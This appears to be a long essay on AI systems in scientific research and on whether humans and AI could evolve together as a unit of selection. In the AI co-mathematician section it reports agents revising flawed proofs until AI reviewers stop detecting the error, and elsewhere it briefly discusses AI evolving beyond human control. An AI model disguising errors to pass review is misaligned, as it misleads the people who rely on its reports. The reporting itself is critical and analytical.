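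Google's researchers tried Co-Scientist on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. The system proposed and ranked existing compounds that might work against it, specialists chose which to test, and laboratory staff applied these to leukaemia cells in culture. Some inhibited the cells at concentrations that would be practical in patients. One of these was KIRA6, which reduced the survival of a leukaemia cell line called KG-1 and was one of three candidates new for this disease. According to Nature Asia, the system also proposed combination therapies. In a separate project, Co-Scientist suggested new targets for treating liver fibrosis, and drugs aimed at those targets reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells.

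The leukaemia test shows that the list contained active compounds, but not that Co-Scientist found them better than anyone else would have. The researchers didn't have a second group of specialists choose drugs without the system, so the success rate has no baseline. That baseline wouldn't be zero, because many compounds harm cancer cells in a dish. Specialists also selected compounds from the AI ranking, which makes it hard to tell how much the ranking itself contributed. A blind test could separate the two effects by comparing compounds that specialists chose unaided, the top compounds in Co-Scientist's ranking, and compounds that specialists picked from that ranking.

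Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes another limit of both Co-Scientist and Robin. Google says Co-Scientist will also work for physics, but both teams present only biological data and mostly simple hypotheses, such as that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. Success with these hypotheses is weak evidence about how the systems would perform in research where the hard part is finding the right question.

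### A proof with a gap in it

In mathematics, it is easier to see who contributed what. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind workbench in which a mathematician talks to a coordinating agent. The two agree on a question and goals, which the mathematician must approve before work starts. The coordinator then sets up parallel workstreams, in which agents search the literature, run calculations and attempt proofs. A workstream counts as complete only when several AI reviewers have all approved its report.

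One early user, Marc Lackenby, gave the system an open problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of problems in group theory. One can describe a group by listing generators and the relations they satisfy. The problem is whether every finite group has a finite description of this kind in which dropping any single relation would make the group infinite. The system started one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it.

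One of the agents first looked for descriptions without the property and found two, but these didn't refute the conjecture, since a group has many descriptions. While discussing the report, an AI reviewer noticed a method that might prove the conjecture, and the workstream switched to that. A reviewer then found a flaw in the resulting proof, and the system marked it as incorrect. Lackenby read it anyway, thought the strategy was very clever, and saw how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the corrected proof, and Lackenby generalised the result and added examples. A final AI review found two minor mistakes, which he fixed.

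The system was a partner here by the three-question test. It chose the strategy, and Lackenby could judge it. He said the system "works best when the user is familiar with the area". Someone who didn't know group theory would have seen a rejected proof and probably abandoned it.

Among other users, Gergely Bérczi got proofs of two conjectures, which mathematicians were still checking in detail when Zheng and colleagues wrote, and Semon Rezchikov got a lemma that passed careful checking. Rezchikov also found out quickly that an idea he could otherwise have spent a week on was a dead end. The developers chose which cases to present and acknowledge that other users found the system less effective, so these cases can't be used to estimate a success rate.

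The system's best-known score, 48% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, measures how well it works without human collaboration. Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. DeepMind switched off the initial conversation and all later human input, and Epoch AI entered the problems itself. The system solved 23 of 48, while its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. This suggests that parallel attempts, tools and AI reviewers help, though the two didn't use equal amounts of computation, because the system had no limit on its number of model calls. The score was a record when Zheng and colleagues reported it in May 2026. One contributor to FrontierMath recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that AI scored only 2% when the first version of the benchmark appeared in December 2024.

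AI reviewers can also fail in ways that affect whether a joint system's results count as knowledge. An agent that can't repair an argument sometimes revises it until the reviewers no longer detect the error. Zheng and colleagues call this false consensus and say it is relatively rare. In other cases the agents never agree, and the argument gets worse with each revision. Early users learned to recognise this and to trust the output less. False consensus is harder for them to notice because the report looks finished and is flawlessly typeset.

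### Research that agents did by themselves

Lackenby supplied a judgement that the AI system lacked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how far agents get without such help. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect that new data differ from the data a model for tables was prepared for. The researchers who had written each paper worded its question without hinting at a promising approach, and later graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

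The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and web access. It did all the engineering, including debugging the machines, running hundreds of experiments and compiling the paper. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but didn't help with the research. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question had expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

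The papers were still bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The reviewers liked the literature searches and some minor findings, and said that the initial hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents then tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak negative results, and presented those results as findings. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

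AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, and over fifteen rounds the agents' own review never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered the experiment. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether AI systems can already judge research and merely fail to act on that judgement, or whether the AI reviewers would reject any paper.

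Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But some of the faults don't depend on taste. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, for instance, which alone would have led to rejection. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. More capable models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them.

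This result looks very different from that of Carl, the system whose papers passed peer review. Noise in conference reviewing may explain part of the difference. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. The original authors had spent months on the question, so they could examine the work far more closely than conference reviewers could.

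Agents do much better when the goal is fixed and a program can check it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives an AI system the code and data of a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a result doesn't require deciding whether it was worth finding, or whether to give up on an experiment, which is where the agents in the NeurIPS test went wrong.

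An experiment with a person in the loop is missing. If the original authors had advised the agent for an hour a day, the papers might have been much better, or the authors might have ended up doing the research themselves.

### When a joint system beats its best part

A person working with an AI may do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared human–AI combinations with whichever of the two was better alone. Across 370 effects from 106 experiments, the combinations did worse on average, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

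In one of their examples, people sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%.

A simple model explains why. Let *x* be the share of cases in which only the person would be right, and *y* the share in which only the AI would be. When exactly one of them is right, suppose the person sides with the correct answer with probability *q*. The pair then beats the AI alone if

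*q* > *y* / (*x* + *y*).

If the errors in the hotel task were independent, *x* would be about 15% and *y* about 33%, so people would have to side with the correct answer in 69% of disagreements to match the AI alone. The pair's accuracy, also 69%, implies that they did so in only about 60%, which is better than chance but worse than always siding with the AI. Real errors are rarely independent, so these figures are only rough estimates.

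The experiments in that analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and few of them used modern language models. Later trials mostly show the same problem. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors cases and asked them to decide on further care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone.

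*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) found that language models on their own identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios, but members of the public using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. That was no better than a control group using any source they liked. Participants often left out information the model needed, and didn't always take up the right suggestion when it gave one. A joint system can therefore lose most of the model's accuracy before users have to decide whether to trust its answer.

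None of these trials tested open-ended research. Brodeur and colleagues came closer by comparing how well human, AI-assisted and AI-led teams reproduced published social science. The AI-led teams did worst. There is little evidence on discovery itself beyond cases like Lackenby's, in which he and an AI system produced a proof that the system had failed to complete and he hadn't found. That fits the model, since Lackenby was very good at telling which parts of the AI's work were right. It also suggests that human partners will add less as AI systems improve, unless people get better at recognising when the system is wrong.

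### The work people still do

**Choosing what to work on** is still up to people, largely because they have kept that decision for themselves. Scientists give Robin and Co-Scientist their goals, and the co-mathematician's designers chose to make it wait for approval of its goals. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning accounts for a tiny fraction of what its agents write. Agents can propose sensible directions, as both NeurIPS authors noticed. Proposals are easy to produce, though, and OpenAI's reluctance to hand over the decision may also reflect doubts about how good the agents' decisions would be.

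AI models' difficulty in deciding when an approach has failed looks more like a limit of ability. The agents in the NeurIPS test had time, money and accurate criticism, but still didn't change course. Zheng and colleagues also found that their models had far worse judgement than people when unplanned difficulties arose. A better model could remove this limit within months, so it would be unwise to build a division of labour around it.

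People also handle the cells and run most physical experiments. In Robin's case, they changed the assay to use beads they already had, for reasons of cost and convenience. Robots can do some laboratory work, but a laboratory that needs to test five drugs only once has little reason to automate the procedure. Cheaper equipment would make more difference here than better language models.

All three reasons apply to checking results. AI systems can check a good deal, but AI reviewers sometimes approve a flawed argument, and journals and companies want a person to answer for the result. The time that checking requires then limits how much of it gets done. Zheng and colleagues point out that a system can generate a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to verify it. A mathematician who receives ten such attempts in a morning has to choose which to read without knowing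 whether any are correct.

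## What a unit of selection is

Some research groups check nearly every result before they build on it, and others check very little. If selection determines which habit becomes common, the outcome depends on what selection acts on. Researchers who skip the checking may do better than their colleagues, while groups with many careful members may do better than other groups. Selection among researchers would then make checking rarer, while selection among groups would make it more common. Biologists have faced this problem with genes, cells and animals, and most of the concepts they use for it don't depend on genes.

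### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduces Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations (fitness is heritable).

A population evolves as long as all three principles hold. The correlation between parents and offspring can come from genes or culture. Individuals don't have to compete for scarce resources, since a population of two bacterial strains with more food than it can use will still evolve if one strain divides faster. The principles also describe selection among groups if "individual" is replaced with "population" or "species" throughout. Lewontin added that biologists had a great deal of theory about selection above the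 level of the individual but almost no direct evidence for it.

The third principle is slightly too strong, because a trait has to be heritable but fitness doesn't. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a generation in which tall people have more children than short people, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height makes no difference to the number of children from then on. The resemblance between parents and offspring can also be weak. Given the other conditions, offspring only need to resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of their parents' generation.

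In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, a disease kills more individuals of type B than of type A, and nobody reproduces. The proportions of the two types change, but he largely agrees with those who see this as only a part of evolution by natural selection. In a further case, every individual splits into two, but type A takes one day to do so and type B takes two. Every individual has two offspring, yet after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. Fitness therefore has to include how soon descendants arrive as well as how many there are.

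### What counts as a descendant

All of this presupposes that we can recognise a descendant. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) starts from a rough idea of reproduction in which specific earlier individuals bring about a new individual of their own kind. Each part of this idea is problematic in some cases.

Reproduction can be hard to tell from growth. A grove of quaking aspen can look like hundreds of trees but have a single root system, and strawberry plants send out runners that turn into separate plants. Some biologists say that none of this is reproduction, because the whole clone is one spread-out individual. The biologist Daniel Janzen described a scattered clone of dandelions as a very large tree without a trunk. Similarly, when a laboratory opens a second site, it can be unclear whether the laboratory has reproduced or just grown.

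Collective entities pose the other difficulty. When a herd of buffalo grows and splits, one can say that the herd has reproduced, or that only the buffalo have. The reasoning behind the second answer would also imply that a human birth is only cells reproducing and arranging themselves in a certain way.

Partnerships between species vary in how far they reproduce as a unit. Some small fish called gobies share a burrow with a shrimp, but the fish and the shrimp breed separately, and Godfrey-Smith thinks it a stretch to say that the pair reproduces. Lichens, which consist of a fungus living with algae or photosynthetic bacteria, are harder to classify because they can reproduce in more than one way. A lichen can shed small packages that contain both partners, which looks like reproduction of the whole. But the fungus can also release its own spores, which form a new lichen only if they meet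 a suitable partner.

Godfrey-Smith calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population, and any member of it a Darwinian individual. He arranges these populations on a spectrum from paradigm cases to marginal ones, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. There is some disagreement about what belongs at the paradigm end. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends his view that competition over reproduction is a core feature. If it is, Lewontin's well-fed bacteria evolve but are presumably not a paradigm case. For research groups, the spectrum is more useful than a strict cutoff because groups often have several parents and unclear boundaries.

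### Replicators and interactors

People have also used "unit of selection" to mean different things. In a herd of deer, for example, the faster animals may escape predators more often. The deer live or die as wholes, but their genes pass down the generations in many copies. Richard Dawkins called anything that gets copied a *replicator*, and called the deer a *vehicle* that houses replicators. The philosopher David Hull narrowed *replicator* to mean an entity that passes on its structure directly. He replaced *vehicle* with *interactor*, an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that makes some replicators spread more than others.

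The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) divides the debate into four questions: which entity is the interactor, which is the replicator, which benefits in the long run, and which ends up with adaptations. People who seemed to disagree about group selection were often answering different questions. Some critics took group selection to require that groups evolve traits for their own good, while Sewall Wright and others required only that groups differ in ways that affect what gets passed on.

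Suppose a laboratory uses a written protocol to check the analyses its AI agents produce. The protocol is the replicator because it gets copied, and the laboratory is the interactor because it wins or loses grants. Other laboratories might download the protocol because it works. The protocol would then spread even if laboratories never reproduced by founding new ones.

For composites, the relevant unit of selection is an interactor that also reproduces. This definition includes heredity, a requirement that *Evolution, Phenotypic Selection, and the Units of Selection* (2022) argues is unnecessary and undesirable. The case of the disease that kills mostly type B gives that view some support, since something is clearly being selected there. But the question about checking concerns later generations, and without heredity a difference in success does not carry over to them.

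Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution by natural selection doesn't need replicators, which are supposed to be faithful copies. On his view, it needs only offspring that resemble their parents more than they resemble others in the population. Children who inherit from two parents, for example, are not copies of either. The fact that research groups don't make exact copies of themselves therefore doesn't rule them out as units of selection.

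### Counting members and counting groups

The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways to measure how well a group is doing. One can count either the individual successors its members leave or the new groups it founds. These measures can rank two groups in opposite orders. If one laboratory leaves 32 researchers who all stay together, and another leaves 18 who split into three laboratories, the first did better by number of researchers and the second by number of laboratories.

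Selection within groups can conflict with selection between groups, as a simple count of members shows. Suppose there are two groups of ten. Eight members check results in the first group and two do in the second, and successors keep the habit of the person they replace. Checking takes time, so in both groups a checker leaves one fewer successor than a colleague who doesn't check. But everyone in the first group leaves more successors than they would in the second, perhaps because the first group's results are more reliable.

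| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Successors per checker | 3 | 1 | |
| Successors per other member | 4 | 2 | |
| Checkers afterwards | 24 of 32 | 2 of 18 | 26 of 50 |
| Share of checkers | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.11 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
| Average successors per member | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The share of checkers falls in each group but rises overall because the first group, which is mostly checkers, now makes up a much larger part of the total.

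The Price equation, named after George Price, separates the two effects. For groups of equal size it reads

*w̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*W*ₖ, *p*ₖ) + E(*W*ₖ Δ*p*ₖ).

Here *p*ₖ is the share of checkers in group *k*, Δ*p*ₖ is the change in that share, and *W*ₖ is the average number of successors per member of the group. On the left, *w̄* is the average number of successors per member across all groups, and Δ*p̄* is the change in the overall share of checkers. E and Cov are the average and covariance across groups.

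The equation follows from the new overall share, which is E(*W*ₖ(*p*ₖ + Δ*p*ₖ)) / *w̄* because a group counts in proportion to the successors it leaves. Multiplying this share by *w̄* and subtracting *w̄p̄* gives E(*W*ₖ*p*ₖ) − *w̄p̄*, which is the covariance, plus E(*W*ₖΔ*p*ₖ).

The covariance is the between-group term. Group 1 is above average on both counts and contributes (3.2 − 2.5)(0.80 − 0.50) = 0.21. Group 2 is below average on both and contributes (1.8 − 2.5)(0.20 − 0.50) = 0.21, so the average is 0.21. The second term describes what happens within groups. It is 3.2 × (−0.05) = −0.16 for group 1 and 1.8 × (−0.089) = −0.16 for group 2, so the average is −0.16. Dividing by mean fitness gives

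Δ*p̄* = (0.21 − 0.16) / 2.5 = 0.02,

which is the rise from 0.50 to 0.52.

A positive between-group term doesn't prove that groups matter, though. Suppose checkers leave three successors and others two, whichever group they are in. Group 1 will still outgrow group 2, just because it has more checkers, and the between-group term comes out at 0.09 although belonging to a group does nothing for anyone. An alternative method, contextual analysis, estimates how a person's success depends on their own habit and on the make-up of their group. In the original example it gives

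successors = 4/3 + (10/3) × (share of checkers in the group) − 1 if the person checks.

A person who checks has one fewer successor as a result, and each additional checker in a group of ten gives every member an extra third of a successor. In the altered example, the group's make-up correctly comes out as having no effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that neither method works for every kind of selection, but that contextual analysis may be better in most cases of selection at several levels.

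The checkers' success in this example is also temporary. If the same formula keeps applying and everyone stays in the group they came from, their overall share reaches about 0.55 in the second round, then falls to 0.54 in the third and just under 0.50 in the fourth. By then group 1 makes up nearly the whole population, and the share of non-checkers within it is growing. Selection between groups can keep working only if something renews the differences between them.

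Group selection depends heavily on how new groups form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every model of group selection before 1978 assumed that migrants from all groups mix in a common pool and that new groups draw their founders from it at random. This mixing removes much of the difference between groups. If the founders of each new group come from a single existing group, far more of the difference survives, and group selection can work under a much wider range of conditions. For example, a new laboratory founded by four people from one careful laboratory would preserve that laboratory's habits better than one that hired its first four members on the open market.

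### Transitions in individuality

Some groups have become so good at reproducing as groups that their members, which used to reproduce independently, now do so only within a larger and more complex individual. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) call this a transition in individuality. They distinguish it from the appearance of a new way of passing on information, such as language, because the two often coincide but don't have to.

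Life contains several layers of such individuals. A honeybee colony competes with other colonies and founds new ones. It consists of bees, which consist of cells, which contain mitochondria descended from free-living bacteria. Selection continues at the lower levels after a higher one appears. Cancer is the best-known result, since cells that don't respond to the body's signals to stop dividing thrive for a while but harm the body. Lewontin gives an example from the mould *Aspergillus*. A mutant particle inside its cells displaces the normal particle as it multiplies, but a mould with only mutant particles dies, so selection among moulds keeps the mutant from taking over.

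A transition is *fraternal* if the parts are of the same kind, as when single cells gave rise to many-celled organisms, and *egalitarian* if they are of different kinds, as when two microbes merged into the ancestor of our own cells. A human–AI composite would be egalitarian. Rainey (2023) points out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that this distinction changes what needs explaining. In a fraternal transition, the hard part is how the group comes to reproduce. Its cells are nearly identical, so offspring groups resemble their parents more or less automatically. Both partners in an egalitarian transition can already reproduce, but heredity is harder to explain because something has to bring the right versions of them together again in the next generation.

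### Scaffolds

One objection to explanations of these transitions is that they are circular. Natural selection is the usual explanation for complicated biological processes such as reproduction. But selection among groups requires groups that already reproduce, so it can't explain how groups began to reproduce.

Rainey's solution is a *scaffold*, an outside condition that makes groups vary, reproduce and inherit before they can do so by themselves. His example is a pond with little oxygen except at the surface. Bacteria can live at the surface if they cling to a reed, where a single cell grows into a floating mat. The mats eventually become too heavy and sink, and then a cell from another mat can settle on the empty reed. The reeds stand far enough apart to keep the mats separate, and each new mat resembles the one its founding cell came from. No cell has evolved any ability to form an organism,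 but cells that grow a little more slowly and make more glue may outcompete the others in the long run, because their mats last longer and get more chances to colonise reeds.

Rainey reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell on the egalitarian case. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differ only in whether they glow red or green, and filled 60 wells of a plastic plate with an equal mixture of the two, which looks yellow. Each well was a community. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and used every sample to start a new community in a fresh plate. In one version they chose the 30 communities closest to an even mixture, and in the other they chose at random. Both versions ran for 35 rounds.

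The green strain grows slightly faster. When Rogers and McConnell chose parent communities at random, green had completely taken over every community by the end. When they selected for colour, the communities stayed yellow. In both versions, offspring communities came from the parent's own cells, so the difference must be due to the link between a community's colour and its chance of being a parent.

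Resemblance was poor at first because nothing tied red cells to green ones. Even when a community is perfectly mixed and half green, the share of green in a random sample of 100 cells has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, so samples with 40% or 60% green are not unusual. Green's faster growth then adds to the error. Selection therefore had to keep removing the failed communities.

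According to Rainey, continued selection should make offspring communities resemble their parents more closely. If one community in ten closely resembles its parent, and a mutation changes how a red cell interacts with green cells and raises that figure to one in two, a parent with two offspring would leave one good copy on average instead of 0.2. Communities with the mutation would soon replace the rest. In computer models, such interactions evolve, and offspring communities continue to resemble their parents after the modeller removes the scaffold. The experiment shows that selection imposed from outside can maintain a mixture despite selection among cells for as long as someone keeps imposing it, but it doesn't show that these interactions evolve or that the resemblance lasts without the scaffold.

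Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, think the circle is wider than the problem of reproduction. Units of selection, individuality and inheritance at the new level are all products of one process, so it is hard to use any of them to track that process. They propose to start from interactions among the members, which an observer can recognise before there is any new individual:

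- In *coordination*, the members only arrange their actions so as not to collide, like pedestrians who each step to the right.
- In *cooperation*, they work together for separate reasons. One employee wants the pay, another wants the prestige, and both need the firm to do well.
- In *collaboration*, they share a goal and the benefit belongs to the group. When a team wins a match, it makes little sense to calculate each player's portion of the win.

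Each of these can serve as a scaffold for the next. Some interactions become so basic that most others depend on them, and the group then has many features of an individual. The group may also be able to reproduce, but not through a single migrant, because one person couldn't know every role in it. Griesemer and Shavit imagine a Neolithic society of hunters, gatherers, farmers and shamans. A party that leaves to found a similar society would need some of each, along with enough of the working relationships between them.

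This breaks the circle, because one can tell whether pedestrians are coordinating without deciding whether crowds reproduce. It is less clear how much this explains. Griesemer and Shavit call it a first rough sketch and leave open how many real transitions follow the sequence. The idea of shared goals also fits people much better than bacteria, which have gone through transitions without having shared goals.

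### Four questions for any candidate

However a candidate came about, four questions determine whether it is a unit of selection. They follow the conditions in Mark Ridley's textbook *Evolution*, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, with his own points about weak resemblance and timing added:

1. Does it vary? There have to be several such entities, and they have to differ in some trait.
2. Does it leave descendants? New entities of the same kind have to come from particular earlier ones.
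3. Do they resemble it? In the trait concerned, descendants have to be more like their own parents than like other members of the parents' generation.
4. Does the variation affect their number? Entities with one version of the trait have to leave more descendants, or leave them sooner, because of it.

| Candidate | Varies? | Leaves descendants? | Do they resemble it? | Does the variation affect their number? |
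|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly through the queen's line | Yes |
| Goby and shrimp in one burrow | Yes | No, they breed separately | – | – |
| Bacterial community chosen by colour | Yes | Yes, when people transfer samples | Somewhat | Yes |
| Bacterial community chosen at random | Yes | Yes, when people transfer samples | Somewhat | No |

Each answer applies to a particular trait. The randomly chosen communities fail the fourth question for colour, but would pass it for any trait that changed how many of their samples survived the transfer.

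A candidate can also pass all four only because of its surroundings. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat, whose work Griesemer and Shavit discuss, calls such groups Darwinian-like and reserves full Darwinian individuality for groups whose own members maintain the necessary conditions. The distinction matters most when the scaffold is removed. If Rogers and McConnell had stopped transferring samples after round 35, their yellow communities would have left no descendants, whereas a honeybee colony can persist without an experimenter's help.

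## Whether people and AI systems could be selected as wholes

AI systems don't have children as people do, so a composite of a person and an AI system doesn't reproduce as a whole. Rainey argued in 2023 that laws and customs could solve this problem by doing for people and their AI devices what Rogers and McConnell did for red and green bacteria.

### AI devices that children inherit

Rainey's argument concerns a person together with a personal AI device:

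1. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents.
2. Devices affect how people fare. Even ordinary phone applications influence whom people choose as partners, how they look after their health and what they buy.
3. A device can't reproduce, but someone can copy the algorithms on a parent's device, which the parent's use has shaped, onto a new device for the child.
4. If a law required everyone to have such a device and to pass on its contents, each person and device together would vary, leave descendants and resemble their parents. The pair would be a unit of selection.
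5. Selection on these pairs would make the partners more dependent on each other, until they no longer needed the law.

The first and third steps are hard to dispute. Parents already hand down phones with their applications and data still on them. The second step needs more support, because selection here depends on how many children people have. A device can make its owner healthier or richer without leading them to have more children, and Rainey offers no measurements.

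The last step is the weakest. It relies on computer models in which interactions between members of a community evolve. The bacterial experiment completed 35 rounds in 70 days, whereas 35 human generations take roughly a thousand years. The law and some way of copying the devices would both have to last for a good part of that time.

Rainey grants that a person and a hammer could also form a composite in principle, since hammers affect people's chances in life and people hand down their designs. But he expects a person and an AI to depend on each other much sooner, because AI learns from its user and responds immediately. He seems right about that, but people can depend on AI without inheriting it. Someone who can't manage without an AI device doesn't need a copy of their mother's, since a new one would do.

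The details of the law would also matter. Rainey thinks copying from one parent would probably work best, because mitochondria inherited from both parents would likely conflict at the child's expense. He also worries that a state or religious group could use the copying to spread algorithms that serve its own goals.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask the question more generally in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, starting from AI's growing place in the infrastructure of human life. People shape AI, and AI increasingly shapes what people think and do. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they suggest that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual" and compare this to the fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cell. The feedback between people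 and AI is real, but the microbes also came to reproduce together. The feedback could continue indefinitely without people and AI ever doing so.

### Three routes to a composite

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is clearer about where reproduction would come from. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces the new part itself instead of merging with an outsider. Most things that lineages produce never lead to a transition. A duplicated gene remains part of the cell, and tools and languages still depend on the people who use them. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and certain shellfish have gone further. Their cells spread from animal to animal and have evolved as separate lineages, but they harm their hosts and have not become part of how the hosts reproduce.

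AI is also a product of an existing lineage. Rainey describes three ways it might become part of a composite, and the table applies the four questions for a unit of selection to each.

| Route | Does the composite vary? | Does it leave descendants? | Do they resemble it? | Does the variation affect their number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI that persists without reproducing | Yes, in how people use the AI | No, only the people do | – | – |
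| 2. AI lineages that reproduce | Yes | Only if the partners' reproduction becomes linked | Only if something reunites the right partners | Possibly |
| 3. AI passed from parents to children | Yes | Yes, given a stable rule of transmission | Yes, if the copy keeps what the parents' use changed | Possibly |

Rainey puts present language models in the first route. Developers retrain and update them, and improvements carry over from one version to the next, but he sees the versions as one system that persists and changes. This resembles Lamarck's idea that organisms pass on what they acquire during life. Such a system can change the conditions under which people evolve and can act as a scaffold for selection on composites. But without reproduction of the composite, Rainey places these systems "largely outside the domain of full Darwinian individuality", so he doesn't claim that people and today's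 chatbots already form a new individual. He also describes a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with particular AI systems.

This verdict assumes that selection needs reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to challenge that assumption. If Darwinian evolution means any change in the distribution of variation caused by interactions with the environment that affect fitness, a population can evolve without its members reproducing. An AI service that outlasts its rivals might then count as a product of selection. But a joint system that persists without reproducing can only keep a habit such as checking results, not pass it to a next generation.

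One could also object that some language models have descendants. Anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it and publish the result, so one model can give rise to many others. People choose which models to copy, as they choose which pigeons or wheat to breed. This makes such models candidates for the second route, but nothing ties a retrained model to the children or successors of the people who used the old one.

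In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) examine when AI systems could evolve by themselves. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that such AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Müller and his colleagues therefore want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. They fear a transition in which AI replaces or dominates people, which wouldn't necessarily produce a composite of people and AI.

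Boudry agrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) begins with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show how close the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable signs that an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls, which would help with the factual part of the dispute.

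Even if AI lineages evolved by themselves, they would be only half of a human–AI composite. A goby and its shrimp partner reproduce separately, so the pair does not reproduce as a unit. For a human–AI pair to do so, something would have to reunite the descendants of particular people with the descendants of their AI partners, even though the AI lineage might go through thousands of generations in one human generation. Rainey thinks that cooperation could align the partners' interests if it benefited both, with policing, sanctions or choice of partners to limit conflict. He expects each partner to keep some autonomy, as in many partnerships between species.

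The third route is again the inherited device, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. An inherited AI system would pass from particular parents to a particular child, whereas a beaver's dam that outlasts its builder usually remains part of the environment of whoever lives there next. This route still lacks a reliable rule of inheritance, since families today pass on phones and accounts haphazardly.

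In 2023, Rainey called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable". The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) emphasises that the later paper doesn't predict such a transition and only sets out how to recognise one. The later position is easier to defend because it treats the lack of reproduction as an open problem.

### Firms that copy themselves

Businesses could provide a quicker way for composites to reproduce. They are distinct from one another, vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily leave descendants. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, attributes this to the cost of training new people and transferring the organisation's structure.

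AI could make this much easier. In Rainey's example, a firm stores its routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and decision procedures in portable AI, and someone copies the AI into a new setting. An accounting firm's AI agents might store its checklists, its records of past mistakes and its method of teaching juniors. A new firm in another city could start with copies of these agents and hire twenty accountants. The new firm would resemble its parent, and market competition would favour the firms that most reliably produced such descendants. Rainey expects such firms to select and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

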